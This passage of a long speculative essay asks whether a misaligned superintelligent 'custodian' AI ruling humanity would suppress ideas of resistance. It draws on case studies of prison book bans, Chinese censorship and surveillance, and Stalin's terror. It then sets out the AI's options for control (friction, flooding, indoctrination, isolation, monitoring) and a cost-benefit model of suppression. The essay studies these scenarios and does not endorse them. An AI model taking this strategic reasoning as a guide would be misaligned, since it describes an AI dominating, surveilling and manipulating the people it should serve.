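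Some of the security bans concern the means of resistance, at least loosely. Vermont's list of nine banned books includes one on tying knots. Michigan banned a Spanish course because prisoners might learn to talk in a language the staff did not understand, which would help them organise. Other bans are very hard to connect with any danger. The title banned in the most states was *Prison Ramen*, a cookbook for making noodles in a cell. Officials objected to its mentions of home-made alcohol and razor blades. Kim mentions a New York prison that tried to ban maps of the moon because they could "present risks of escape".

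Mailroom staff, whose jobs require only a high-school diploma, make many of these decisions. A clerk may be blamed for letting in a book that later features in a riot but rarely hears again about banning a cookbook, and that alone could produce long lists of banned books. On appeal, more senior reviewers overturned 22% of bans in New York and 0.5% in Virginia. One of the bans New York overturned was on *The Wretched of the Earth*, in which Frantz Fanon defends violence against colonial rule.

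It is doubtful that any of this makes prisons safer. *Free Their Minds* points to the lack of data showing that books cause disturbances. Officials might answer that they have kept out the books that would have caused them. If that were so, states that admitted *Blood in the Water* should have had more disturbances than New York, and nobody seems to have shown that they did.

### What Chinese censors delete

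Individual cases may be unrepresentative, and people tend to remember the most foolish bans. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of the posts, mostly within a day of posting.

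Online discussion comes in bursts, so the researchers identified 87 sudden surges in posting and found the event behind each one. For every surge they calculated

(share deleted during the surge) − (share deleted at other times).

The difference averaged 27 percentage points when the event involved protests or crowds, people who had organised them before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to them. It was −1 point for government policies and −4 for other news. A surge of comment about a policy, even an unpopular one, did not bring more deletion.

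They then compared posts that criticised the government with posts that supported it. On three events linked to collective action (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), censors deleted about 80% of both. On three policy subjects, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of both. One surviving post called the one-child policy brutal, and another accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy. Yet the censors removed a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which was unrelated to politics but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

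So the censors were mostly trying to keep people from gathering, and organisation is a means of resistance. A follow-up experiment in 2014 supported the same conclusion. The three researchers posted their own texts on Chinese sites and set up a site with the usual censoring software to learn how it worked. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* sums up both studies as showing that the government fears collective action, not criticism.

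That claim is probably too strong. The 2013 study could not include posts that automatic filters had blocked, or that people never wrote because they feared arrest, and those may have been the most threatening. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later pointed out that some of the surviving criticism was about policies the government had asked for comments on. The censors also constantly deleted pornography and criticism of censorship. King and colleagues observe that people could attack every leader and policy except the censors and their work.

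Leaving criticism online can also help a government learn which officials and policies people hate. This is otherwise hard to find out because, as Kuran argued, some people hide their views. A custodian might value such information too, unless it could already tell what people thought.

### Acting before anyone protests

In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes China's surveillance system as preventive repression, as opposed to cracking down after something has happened. Deleting posts that might lead to a protest is an example. Pei thinks the system depends less on facial recognition than on the many people who work for it.

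Other governments also act early, and not only against ideas. *Fight the Youth* (Nordås and Davenport, 2013) found more repression between 1976 and 2000 in countries with unusually large numbers of people aged 15 to 24, even after accounting for how much protest there was. In a guest post about the article, Ragnhild Nordås writes that it covered 154 countries and that the pattern held in democracies as well as autocracies.

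The governments seem to have used people's age to guess what they might do. The guess has some basis, since Kumove and Dyrstad (2025) found in *Do Youth Bulges Affect Voting and Protesting?* that people in Africa become less likely to protest as they get older. But most young people never rebel, and these governments arrested, tortured and killed people to prevent challenges that might not have come. A custodian that reasoned the same way could act against all readers of Locke because a few might be dangerous.

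Better information might let a ruler leave the harmless majority alone, and Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance does this. A dictator who cannot tell radicals from moderates has to spend money on hospitals and welfare to keep the moderates from joining a revolt. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

Xu tested this by studying the Golden Shield, a digital surveillance system that reached some Chinese counties earlier than others. It linked identity records with internet monitoring, and later with street cameras. For example, when someone on a blacklist of petitioners bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

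Counties whose prefectures completed the first phase early later spent between about 4% and 12% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. In counties that piloted the cameras, the police arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. Spending on welfare grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already caught most activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

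The police became more selective, as Xu predicted, but they did not become tolerant of ideas. About 82% of the arrests in the data were for political offences such as association, speech and spreading information. Better surveillance helped the police find people who said or did forbidden things.

### Whether more power brought more tolerance

The main cases compare as follows.

| Controller | Advantage | Means removed | Ideas left alone | What followed |
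|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiberius | Large, but his guards could kill him | Senators' armies | Older praise of the Republic's defenders | The burned history survived |
| Slave states | Very large locally, with enemies in the north | Guns, travel, meetings, literacy | Supervised religion | No revolt as large as Turner's until war brought an army |
| British India | Large, but dependent on Indians | Guns and artillery | Most English books | Independence after more than a century |
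| New York prisons | Overwhelming inside the walls | Weapons, free movement, the map | The rest of the Attica history, after a lawsuit | No known unrest caused by the book |
| China in 2011 | Large | Posts that could bring crowds together | Much criticism of policy | Tighter censorship after 2012 |

In the table, tolerance does not rise with power. New York's prison officials had the most secure position of any controller, yet they banned a history book for six years. The British let Indians read Mill, even though Indians could have made the country ungovernable by staying at home. But differences in law and culture could hide a real effect of power, so it is better to follow each controller over time.

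Tiberius inherited a more settled empire than Augustus had won, but he was less tolerant of the same book. The British relaxed their control of newspapers in India in 1882 and tightened it in 1910, when the nationalist movement had grown but still had far fewer weapons than they did. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes closer surveillance in China after 2012, along with tighter control of the media and the internet. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* likewise describes a crackdown on subversive speech alongside new technology for anticipating protests. Xi Jinping took power at the end of 2012, so the change may have come from him rather than from the technology.

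A ruler's alarm seems to predict censorship better than his strength does. Georgia's legislators acted within weeks of finding sixty pamphlets, although the balance of force between masters and slaves had not changed. An alarmed ruler may have noticed a real danger, but New York's officials gave no sign that they had discovered a new danger in 2016 or that it had gone away in 2022.

Controllers restricted the means of resistance much more consistently than ideas. Slaveholders kept guns from slaves before and after Walker. The British repealed the press law but kept the Arms Act, and New York allowed the book but kept the map out. In each case the restriction on means was older or lasted longer than the one on ideas. This fits a weaker version of the tolerance argument, in which a controller cares about means first and about ideas only sometimes. It does not fit the claim that a secure controller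 has no reason to bother with ideas, or at least it suggests that human controllers did not see it that way.

The sample probably makes rulers look more censorious than they were. Book burnings and lawsuits leave records, but there is usually no record of a ruler seeing a pamphlet and doing nothing. An unknown number of governors and wardens may have been as relaxed as Kant's Frederick.

### How far a custodian would resemble them

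All these controllers had rivals. Sejanus used a book to destroy a man who had insulted him. Tiberius, in turn, had to worry about Sejanus, and had him executed six years later. Slaveholders feared abolitionists who had newspapers, votes and eventually an army. A custodian without a rival AI would have no such enemies, so any censorship that was aimed at rivals is little evidence of what the custodian would do.

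They also needed other people's work. Slaves grew the cotton, and Indians collected the taxes and filled most of the army. Prisons need prisoners' labour far less, but they cannot run without guards. In February 2025 thousands of New York's prison officers went on an illegal strike, and the governor had to deploy the National Guard. Xu notes that dictators have reason to fear the large staffs that in-person surveillance requires, and that digital surveillance reduces this risk. A custodian run by machines could reduce it much further.

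Pride and ideology explain another part of the record. The Chinese censors who suppressed criticism of themselves did it for their own sake, not to prevent a revolt. Slaveholders wanted to believe that slaves were contented, and a slave who read Walker made that harder to believe. Much prison censorship targets sexual material. A superintelligence might have nothing like pride, but nobody knows what a misaligned one would want. An AI that had learned from human writing could have picked up some of our dislike of being insulted.

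Without rivals, dependence and pride, there would have been little reason to prosecute Cordus, and the British would hardly have needed a press law. These factors explain less about the prison bans. Prison officials had no rival who could use a cookbook against them, and many of their decisions look like crude precautions by people who did not have time to read the books or watch every reader. PEN America's *Prison Banned Books Week Toolkit* (2023) reports that 84% of prisons now accept books only from approved sellers, a rule that saves staff from judging the contents. A superintelligence could read every book in a moment and would have much less need for such precautions.

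These objections mostly suggest that a custodian would be more tolerant than human rulers, but several of the controllers became more lenient under outside pressure. Ripon went to India after a British election brought in William Gladstone, who had denounced the press law. Thompson sued New York, and the state changed its policy four months later. No voter or judge could put pressure on a custodian, so it would leave such books alone only if it had its own reasons to.

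## What a controller can do instead of banning ideas

New York's prisons eventually allowed a history of a prison revolt with its map removed, a compromise between banning the book and leaving it alone. A custodian AI could choose from many such compromises. It could let people read anything and police only what they did, or it could keep books available but make sure that hardly anyone wanted to read them. If one of these policies kept the AI safe, it would not need to ban Locke, even if his work led some readers to look for ways to resist.

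### Policing acts and removing instructions

Spinoza recommended monitoring acts, and the drone police described in the forum exchanges would be one way to do it. The guards would have to recognise which acts were dangerous. The officers at Colditz sawed up bed slats and sewed sleeping bags together to build their glider, and either job could have looked like housekeeping. A superintelligence would be far better than the German guards at working out what the pieces were for. But conspiracies consist mostly of talk, and a controller that stops people from agreeing to hide a chip is policing speech. To leave speech alone, it would have to let them agree and then catch the first person who acted.

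A plot that monitoring misses may have no visible effect at first, so a custodian that had found no plots for a century could not tell from that alone whether people had stopped plotting or had learned to hide. It could test its guards by staging plots, much as undercover inspectors test airport screeners. In 2015 such inspectors got fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Superintelligent guards would presumably do better, but a staged plot tests only for tricks the custodian has already thought of.

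The custodian could also remove instructions and leave the arguments. It could sort them quickly because it could read every book ever printed. Predicting which harmless facts somebody might combine would be harder, and a gap can itself reveal something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that American and British physicists were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. A custodian could rewrite the books to hide the gaps, but then it would be doing what the Party does in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People might also remember the missing material or work it out again. The custodian would find out when somebody knew something that no permitted source contained, for example when a teenager could explain how a transformer works.

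### Making books tedious to reach

In *Censored*, Margaret Roberts (2018) argues that most censorship in China works by inconvenience. She divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they say or read. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach but still available, so Roberts compares it to a tax. Flooding buries the information under other material. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, is mostly friction, because people can get past it with a VPN, a program that routes a connection through a computer abroad.

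Few people bother to get past China's internet firewall. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city-dwellers, 60% had ever used the internet, and only about half of those knew the firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Just 5% of everyone surveyed had ever got past it. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that many of those who knew it was possible but hadn't done it said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid.

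Open censorship seems to provoke people more than hidden censorship does. In one experiment in *Censored*, participants who met a block page when they tried to read an article online were more likely than others to keep looking for material on its subject, and less likely afterwards to support regulation of the internet. Roberts also compared similar users who had written similar posts, some of which censors had deleted. The users who lost a post wrote more on the same topic and complained more about censorship. A slow or broken link doesn't have this effect, because people often blame the computer. The Chinese government therefore reserves punishment mostly for journalists, activists and others with large audiences.

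To flood online discussion, the Chinese government pays people to post under false names. Roberts and her colleagues estimated that these people write about 448 million posts a year, mostly cheerful ones, and that they post more during a crisis. They rarely argue with critics, because the aim is to change the subject. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says that heavy repression can deprive a government of information about its own people, whereas friction and flooding let news keep reaching the central government.

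A superintelligence could do all this using almost none of its resources. Without giving anyone a ban to object to, it could write millions of enjoyable books that had nothing to do with politics and rank Locke's works so low in search results that few people would find them.

Friction works only while people can do without the information. After chemicals exploded at a warehouse in Tianjin in 2015, many more people used VPNs for a few days. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) reports the same effect on a larger scale during the pandemic. Under a custodian, a sudden rise in requests for a dull, hard-to-find book would be a sign that the policy was failing.

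Deterring people by taking up their time also works only if they are short of it. City-dwellers in China have jobs, but people who live entirely on what machines provide might have decades to spare. The custodian would then have to rely on the enjoyable books to keep them busy.

A worse problem with friction is that it keeps out casual readers but lets through determined ones, who are the people the suppression argument is about. The Chinese government can tolerate this because it mainly fears crowds, and according to Roberts, the firewall separates the sceptics who get past it from the public they would need to reach. A custodian would have more to fear from ten gifted engineers than from a crowd, so it might use friction mainly to identify which readers to watch.

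### When a ban sends people looking for tools

On September 29, 2014, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which millions of people used every day, on the mainland. Protesters in Hong Kong had begun a sit-in three days earlier, and the block was reportedly meant to keep people on the mainland from seeing photographs of police using tear gas. In her testimony, Roberts described a study of the block that she and William Hobbs published in 2018.

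Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. An average of 6,368 people in this sample posted each day before the block, and 3,376 after it. So 53% carried on, which now required a VPN. An app called VPN Express went from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China overnight. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a forum where users were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram.

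A VPN opens every blocked site, not just the one its user wanted. On the day of the block, the number of people in China opening Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. They were not dissidents. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists and athletes, and one newcomer was delighted to have found Justin Bieber. On their first day they wrote about politics in Hong Kong less than established users did, but by the second day they had nearly caught up. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked received about 160,000 extra views on the 29th, and the pages that gained readers included some on the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. (These counts include readers outside China.)

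Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which people want to see something because someone is trying to hide it. Interest in Instagram did not grow, and almost half of its users stopped using it. The rest just wanted to keep sharing photographs, and the tool they got to do so led some of them to politics.

Some of the effect lasted. When the jailed Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many of the Twitter users discussing his death had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-ups would predict. These newcomers were less likely than the average user to take up politics, but a great many had joined.

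In this case, suppression itself clearly made people look for means, but banning Locke probably wouldn't. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a ban is sudden, people have no good substitute for what was banned, and they are unlikely to be punished for getting round the ban. Few people read Locke regularly. A custodian would run more risk if it abruptly took away a popular game because some of the code was useful for building an AI. It could reduce that risk by acting slowly, as the Chinese government did when it slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely.

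The users were also able to download VPNs, though by January 2015 the government had made these much less reliable. A custodian that ran every network might leave no such tool for people to find, but they could still turn to each other for banned material. Hobbs and Roberts give the example of loyal readers of a newly banned author who find an illegal bookseller and discover that he stocks many other banned titles.

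### Teaching children something else

A custodian could also shape what people want to read, long before they think of reading Locke. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of giving students a correct view of the world. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured how well this worked.

Different provinces switched in different years, and within a province only students just starting high school got the new books. Two students a year apart could therefore have gone through quite different courses. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Leaving out some refinements, they estimated the effect of the books as

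(change in attitudes between year groups in provinces that switched) − (change between the same year groups in provinces that did not).

The subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces and any nationwide change in attitudes. Nearly 95% of the students picked out the cover of the textbook the researchers expected them to have used, so the schools evidently followed the plan.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They also considered China more democratic; the word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one. But they were warier of free markets and of democracy without limits. These shifts were mostly between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. The researchers calculated that, on the median question, the new books led 8% of the students who would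 otherwise have disagreed with the government to agree with it.

The books did not always work. Students became slightly less keen on protecting the environment, the opposite of what the government wanted, though the change was too small to rule out chance. Their political activity did not change detectably either, but students in Beijing have few chances to be politically active. Cantoni and colleagues also mention research which found that government efforts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired.

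The suppression argument is about unusual people, so the average student may be the wrong one to look at. Suppose hostility to the custodian follows a bell curve, and only people at least three standard deviations above the average would spend their lives looking for a way out. Among eight billion people, that would be about 10.8 million. Schooling that lowered everyone's hostility by 0.2 standard deviations, the top of the range in China, would leave about 5.5 million. To leave fewer than one, the custodian would have to lower it by about 3.3 standard deviations, more than sixteen times as much. Real attitudes may not follow a bell curve, and a superintelligence would surely teach more effectively than Chinese textbooks. Still, lessons that change a whole population slightly are a weak defence against a small number of very hostile people.

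The custodian might also find it hard to tell whether the lessons had worked, since pupils learn which answers their teachers like. It would learn more from what pupils did when they thought they weren't being tested. At Peking University, students who had used the new textbooks were less likely to own stocks and bonds, which suggests their doubts about markets were real.

### Keeping people apart

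Ideas become dangerous to many rulers only when people organise around them. In Russia, larger cities had fewer protesters when their social media users were split between two networks. A controller could divide people much more thoroughly by deciding who can meet or write to whom.

Walls alone may not be enough to stop people from communicating. In 1965 American prisoners of war in Hanoi, many of them in solitary cells, began tapping messages to one another. They arranged 25 letters in a five-by-five grid and tapped the row and then the column of each letter. They used this code to pass on names, news and orders from senior officers. The guards punished prisoners for tapping but never stopped it.

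A superintelligence would hear and understand every tapped message, and could settle groups of people on different planets. But isolating every individual would harm people badly, and a custodian that kept humans because it cared faintly about them would probably not want that. Separating communities while leaving families and villages together would prevent mass movements, the kind of resistance it has least reason to fear, but not small conspiracies, which need only a few people who trust one another. If the barriers between communities leaked, it might notice the same joke or slogan in two places that were supposed to have no contact.

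### Keeping people content

In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley imagined a state that hardly needs police. It conditions people from before birth to like the lives it has planned for them, and gives them soma, a pleasant drug, for any unhappiness that remains. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's Controllers, explains the system to the Savage, a young man who grew up outside it reading Shakespeare. Mond calls heroism a symptom of "political inefficiency". People are so comfortable that they have nothing to be heroic about, and the state arranges their lives so that they are almost never alone.

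In Huxley's Brave New World, the controller Mond keeps the Bible and other old religious books in a safe, even though the population has been conditioned since before birth. In an earlier chapter he tells a group of students why they learn no history. When the Savage asks why the books are kept from people, Mond answers that they are old and that people would find them shocking. He doesn't mention revolt, and he has little reason to. When the Savage tried earlier to free some workers by throwing their soma out of a window, they attacked him, and the police calmed everyone down with soma vapour. When keeping people content fails, Mond separates them from the rest of society, as he does with two citizens who don't fit in, whom he sends to live on islands with other misfits.

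"Living with AGI", a 2025 EA Forum post by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, describes an AI custodian that does much the same. It keeps a small number of people as caretakers who could repair its machines after a disaster such as a severe solar flare. It keeps them happy because, the writer argues, revolts begin when people believe an alternative is possible, and they don't necessarily start among the most oppressed. Within a few generations, no one would know of any other life, and people would police themselves.

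In both stories, contentment depends on ignorance of the past. The caretakers accept their lives partly because they have never heard of a different one, so the AI must already have removed Locke, Zweig and the stories people's grandparents told. This is more thorough suppression than banning a few books. An AI could try to keep people content without removing these books and stories, but it would then be relying on comfort alone. The evidence that comfort works is mixed. Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their government, but Douglass wanted freedom more whenever his life improved.

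A. Nobody lists several ways the plan could go wrong. People might change genetically over many generations. They might become too docile to improvise a repair, which was the reason for keeping them. Limits on having children might cause resentment that conditioning could not remove. Or a disaster might cut people off from the AI, and they would discover they could manage without it. The last is especially awkward for the AI, because it keeps caretakers for the times when it has broken down and cannot watch them. The writer doesn't expect humans to survive at all and calls the essay "a little weak", which is fair, but the point about breakdowns would apply to any AI that kept people as a backup.

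If contentment were wearing off, boredom would probably show first. People would ask for larger doses or new amusements, and some would become curious about the old books.

### Whether permitted thought is free

A custodian that let people read Locke could forbid it the next day. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people in this position are not free, however well the AI treats them. He uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest its decisions, and citizens can do this because, as a last resort, they can overthrow the government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow concludes that it would dominate people even if it never wanted to harm them.

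Sparrow argues that even if developers could guarantee that the AI would always want what is good for people, it would still dominate them, because domination depends on what a master can do, not on what it wants to do. To avoid this, the AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

Sparrow is writing about a friendly AI, so his argument applies more strongly to a custodian that does not share human aims. If he is right, tolerance could also have some of the effects of a ban. He expects people to try to please an AI with this much power over them, as dogs and cats please their owners, so someone persuaded by reading Locke might keep quiet about it even though no rule required it.

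Defenders of negative liberty, the view that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them, would reply to Sparrow that a person with access to Locke can do something that a person under a ban cannot, so it seems odd to call them equally unfree. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a related objection to Pettit in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017). Any group of citizens large enough to overthrow a government could also turn on a neighbour, so if the mere power to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Sparrow could answer that a custodian's power is far greater and much harder to escape. But his argument is about the reader's status and doesn't address what the reader might do next. *The Columbian Orator* affected Douglass even though he was a slave when he read it.

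In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), Herbert Marcuse argued that rulers could benefit from dissent, and that much of what western societies called tolerance served oppression. He thought that in a society under total administration, people who protest in approved ways strengthen the system, because their protests seem to prove that democratic liberties still exist when those liberties no longer have any effect. Free speech then becomes "an instrument for absolving servitude". A superintelligence that controlled humans could benefit in the same way from letting them read Locke, if they pointed to his books as evidence that they were not really prisoners.

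A review of Marcuse's work in The New York Review of Books in October 1969 rejected his assumption that most people could no longer hear radical criticism. The reviewer wrote that people were often confused and unhappy, but also often hopeful and critical. Marcuse had said that the goal of tolerance is truth, but the reviewer thought it was rationality, which requires people to leave their beliefs open to refutation. The reviewer's example was Soviet Marxism, which became irrational once the state protected it from criticism. If that is right, people under a custodian would gain something from arguing about Locke even if their arguments never changed how it ruled.

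Marcuse's argument also fits a custodian less well than a government. A custodian that did not need people's votes or work would gain little from the appearance of freedom except, perhaps, quieter subjects. If it did want them quiet, it would have a reason to keep the books, because reading about revolt might satisfy people who would otherwise attempt one. The tolerance argument leaves this reason out. But Marcuse added that the same liberties remain a precondition for real opposition. People who had kept debating when they ought to have disobeyed would be more ready to act if the custodian ever failed.

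## Weighing the remaining risk against the cost of suppression

Even a custodian AI that watched everyone closely would run some risk that someone who had read Locke would find a way to hurt it. Suppressing ideas of resistance might reduce that risk, but it would use resources and destroy part of human culture. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers below are mostly invented, but they are useful for finding which quantities the answer depends on.

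### What the AI would compare

Let *p* be the chance of a harmful revolt if the AI leaves the ideas alone, and *q* the chance if it suppresses them. Let *L* be the loss a revolt would cause, *C* the cost of suppression, and *V* the value, to the AI, of whatever suppression destroys. The AI does better to suppress when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C* + *V*.

For a revolt to do harm, people must look for means, obtain them and do damage with them, so

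*p* = (chance that people seek means) × (chance that seekers obtain them) × (chance that they then do damage).

Suppression mainly lowers the chance that people seek the means to resist. If it halves that chance and changes nothing else, it halves *p*. Guards and confiscation lower the other two chances.

The tolerance argument relies on the AI's power. A more powerful AI does have less to fear, because people are less likely to obtain the means to resist it or do damage with them. But it can also suppress books using a smaller share of its resources. If growth in its power made both the expected harm and the resources needed for suppression a thousand times smaller, as shares of what it owned, whichever was larger before would still be larger. We therefore can't predict what the AI would do from its power advantage alone.

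The value of the culture need not shrink in the same way. If the AI always valued uncensored human culture at some fixed share of its resources, that value would eventually outweigh both the risk and the cost. Christiano made a similar point about killing people in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that when the costs are so small, even tiny preferences either way will dominate. A tiny preference could also favour suppression, for example if the AI disliked criticism.

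### Two revolts of different sizes

Everything here is measured as a share of the AI's total resources. Suppose the remaining risk over its whole reign is one in a billion (the limit Christiano gave for serious inconvenience), and suppression halves that risk but uses 10^-13 of the AI's resources.

If the worst a revolt could do was destroy a millionth of the AI's resources, suppression would gain it

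(5 × 10^-10) × 10^-6 = 5 × 10^-16.

The gain from suppressing the books is 1/200 of the cost, so the AI should tolerate them even if it cares nothing for them. If a revolt could destroy everything, the gain would be 5 × 10^-10, which is 5,000 times the cost, and the AI should suppress them.

The two policies are equally good for the AI when a revolt could destroy one five-thousandth of its resources. People burning warehouses would never destroy close to that much, but a rival AI might destroy more, and so might a revolt by the custodian's own agents. With these numbers, the case for suppression depends on whether people could ever cause a disaster of that kind.

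The result for the smaller revolt could change if suppression took fewer resources than assumed. For an AI that collected all the Sun's output, 10^-13 of that output would be about 4 × 10^13 watts, roughly twice what humanity uses now and far more than it should take to remove some books. If suppression took only 10^-16, or about 38 gigawatts, it would be worthwhile even against the smaller revolt. But a ban could also lead people to look for means they would not otherwise have sought, as China's block on Instagram did. If it provoked more people than it stopped, *q* would be higher than *p*, and the AI should not suppress the books even if doing so took no resources.

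### What uncensored culture would have to be worth

To reverse the result for the larger revolt, the AI would have to value what it destroyed at more than

5 × 10^-10 − 10^-13 ≈ 5 × 10^-10,

or about half a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt thought that sparing humans would use less than a billionth. An AI that was willing to give up a full billionth for humans would have to care as much about leaving their culture uncensored as about everything else it was paying for.

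An AI might care that much if it kept people to study them. One commenter under Soares's post complained that he had left out the value humans could have for trade and science. An AI that wanted to know how a civilisation develops when left to itself would spoil the study by changing what people can read.

But the AI could keep a copy of every book for itself, as Mond does with the Bible in *Brave New World*. It would then lose only the value of having living people read the books and argue about them. And an AI that altered humans to suit its own tastes, as Soares expects, might prefer that their libraries not include Locke.

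Whether the AI would spare ideas of resistance also depends on whether it values human culture piece by piece or as a whole. If these ideas made up 1% of the value it saw in human culture, it would spare them only if it valued the whole culture at 5 × 10^-8 of its resources or more. If it cared instead about keeping the culture intact, as a collector may want a manuscript with no pages missing, removing these ideas could destroy most of the value.

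### The same sum spent on monitoring

Suppose the AI could also halve the risk by devoting another 10^-13 to monitoring human acts. Monitoring would bring the same gain as suppression without destroying any culture, so the AI should start with it. Suppression would then halve the remaining risk, for a further gain of 2.5 × 10^-10. That gain is still far larger than the cost of suppression, so an AI that did not value the culture would do both.

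The AI could also keep adding monitoring. If spending each further 10^-13 halved the risk again, thirteen rounds would be worthwhile and would reduce the risk to about 1.2 × 10^-13. Suppression would then gain only 6 × 10^-14, less than the AI would spend on it. An AI with no interest in human culture would leave the books alone because monitoring had already made it safe enough.

Monitoring would probably become less effective as the AI added more of it. A sensible AI would already be doing the monitoring that worked well and took few resources, so the remaining risk would come mostly from things that guards are bad at noticing. If putting another 10^-13 into monitoring reduced the risk by only 1%, the gain would be 10^-11, one-fiftieth of the gain from suppression.

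More monitoring could also affect how many people look for means of resistance. Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can frighten citizens, because they expect a well-informed government to repress more, but can also encourage dissent by giving them a chance to coordinate when they have access to public information.

### A small risk over billions of years

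All of this treats one in a billion as the risk for the AI's whole reign. If it were the risk for each year, a revolt would be almost certain within the five billion years or so that the Sun has left:

1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(5 × 10^9) ≈ 99.3%.

Even a yearly risk of 10^-12 would add up to about 0.5% over that time.

If a revolt would take everything from the AI from then on, a revolt at a random moment would on average destroy half the value of its reign. A 0.5% chance of revolt therefore means an expected loss of about 0.25% of that value. Halving the risk would save about 0.125%. If suppression used 10^-13 of the AI's resources each year, that saving would be more than ten billion times what suppression used. To tolerate the books, the AI would have to value uncensored culture at more than a thousandth of everything it had.

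That assumes the AI cares as much about the distant future as about the present. If it valued each year 0.9 times as much as the one before, as in the earlier example based on Thompson's model, halving the same yearly risk would gain it only about 5 × 10^-12. A much weaker liking for human culture would then be enough to protect the books.

The yearly risk would also probably fall rather than stay constant, as people who had built AI systems died and the custodian spread beyond Earth. If it started at 10^-12 and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 2 × 10^-10, which is 25 million times smaller than 0.5%.

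The yearly risks are also not independent, so they can't simply be multiplied by the number of years. The custodian's defences either have a flaw that humans could find or they don't. If the chance of such a flaw is one in a million, the total risk cannot exceed one in a million, however long people search. A long period without incident would be weak evidence that there was no flaw.

The risk could also rise if people added to a secret body of knowledge in every generation, or if the custodian built new agents less reliable than the old ones.

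If the danger came mostly in the early years, the AI could ban the books for a few centuries and then return them. But by then nobody would remember life without a custodian or have heard about it from someone who did. People could read Zweig's memoir again, but they would have no grandparents who could tell them about travelling without permits.

### Punishing people who were never a threat

Banning Locke would mostly affect people who would never have harmed the AI. Stalin's terror shows how far a ruler may go when he has to guess who his enemies are. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) argue in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not his enemies.

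They set out the model in a working version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007). A share *α* of the population are enemies, and a revolt succeeds if their share exceeds *θ*. The secret police label each person as an enemy or not, and are right with probability *ρ*. Among the people they label as enemies, the share who really are is

*t* = *ρα* / (*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)).

To be safe, the dictator has to remove a share of the population equal to

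(*α* − *θ*) / (*t* − *θ*).

Suppose 10% of people are enemies, the dictator can survive 5%, and the police are right 90% of the time. Because loyal people far outnumber enemies, only half of the people the police label as enemies are enemies. The dictator removes about 11% of the population, which is more than the total number of his enemies, and half of those he removes are innocent. With perfect information he would remove about 5.3%, all of them enemies. If he could survive 10%, he would remove nobody, much as the tolerance argument implies.

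In July 1937 Stalin's secret police set limits of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences for a campaign that was supposed to last four months. It lasted more than a year, and the police sentenced about 387,000 people to death and 381,000 to prison. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the campaign, told his officials it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". In 1930 the main targets had been richer peasants, whom the police could recognise by things like their livestock. About a third of those arrested that year were executed or imprisoned, compared with 85% in 1937.

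Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that three campaigns in one country cannot test their model. The model also leaves out conflicts between Stalin and his officials. Yet regional police chiefs lobbied for higher limits, and ambition or fear may explain many of the deaths. Stalin also decided who counted as an enemy, so it is hard to say how many enemies there were.

The model suits a ruler who fears a mass revolt. If a revolt against a custodian needed only a few people, *θ* would be close to zero, and even a very powerful ruler would remove every suspect.

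### What frightened people hide

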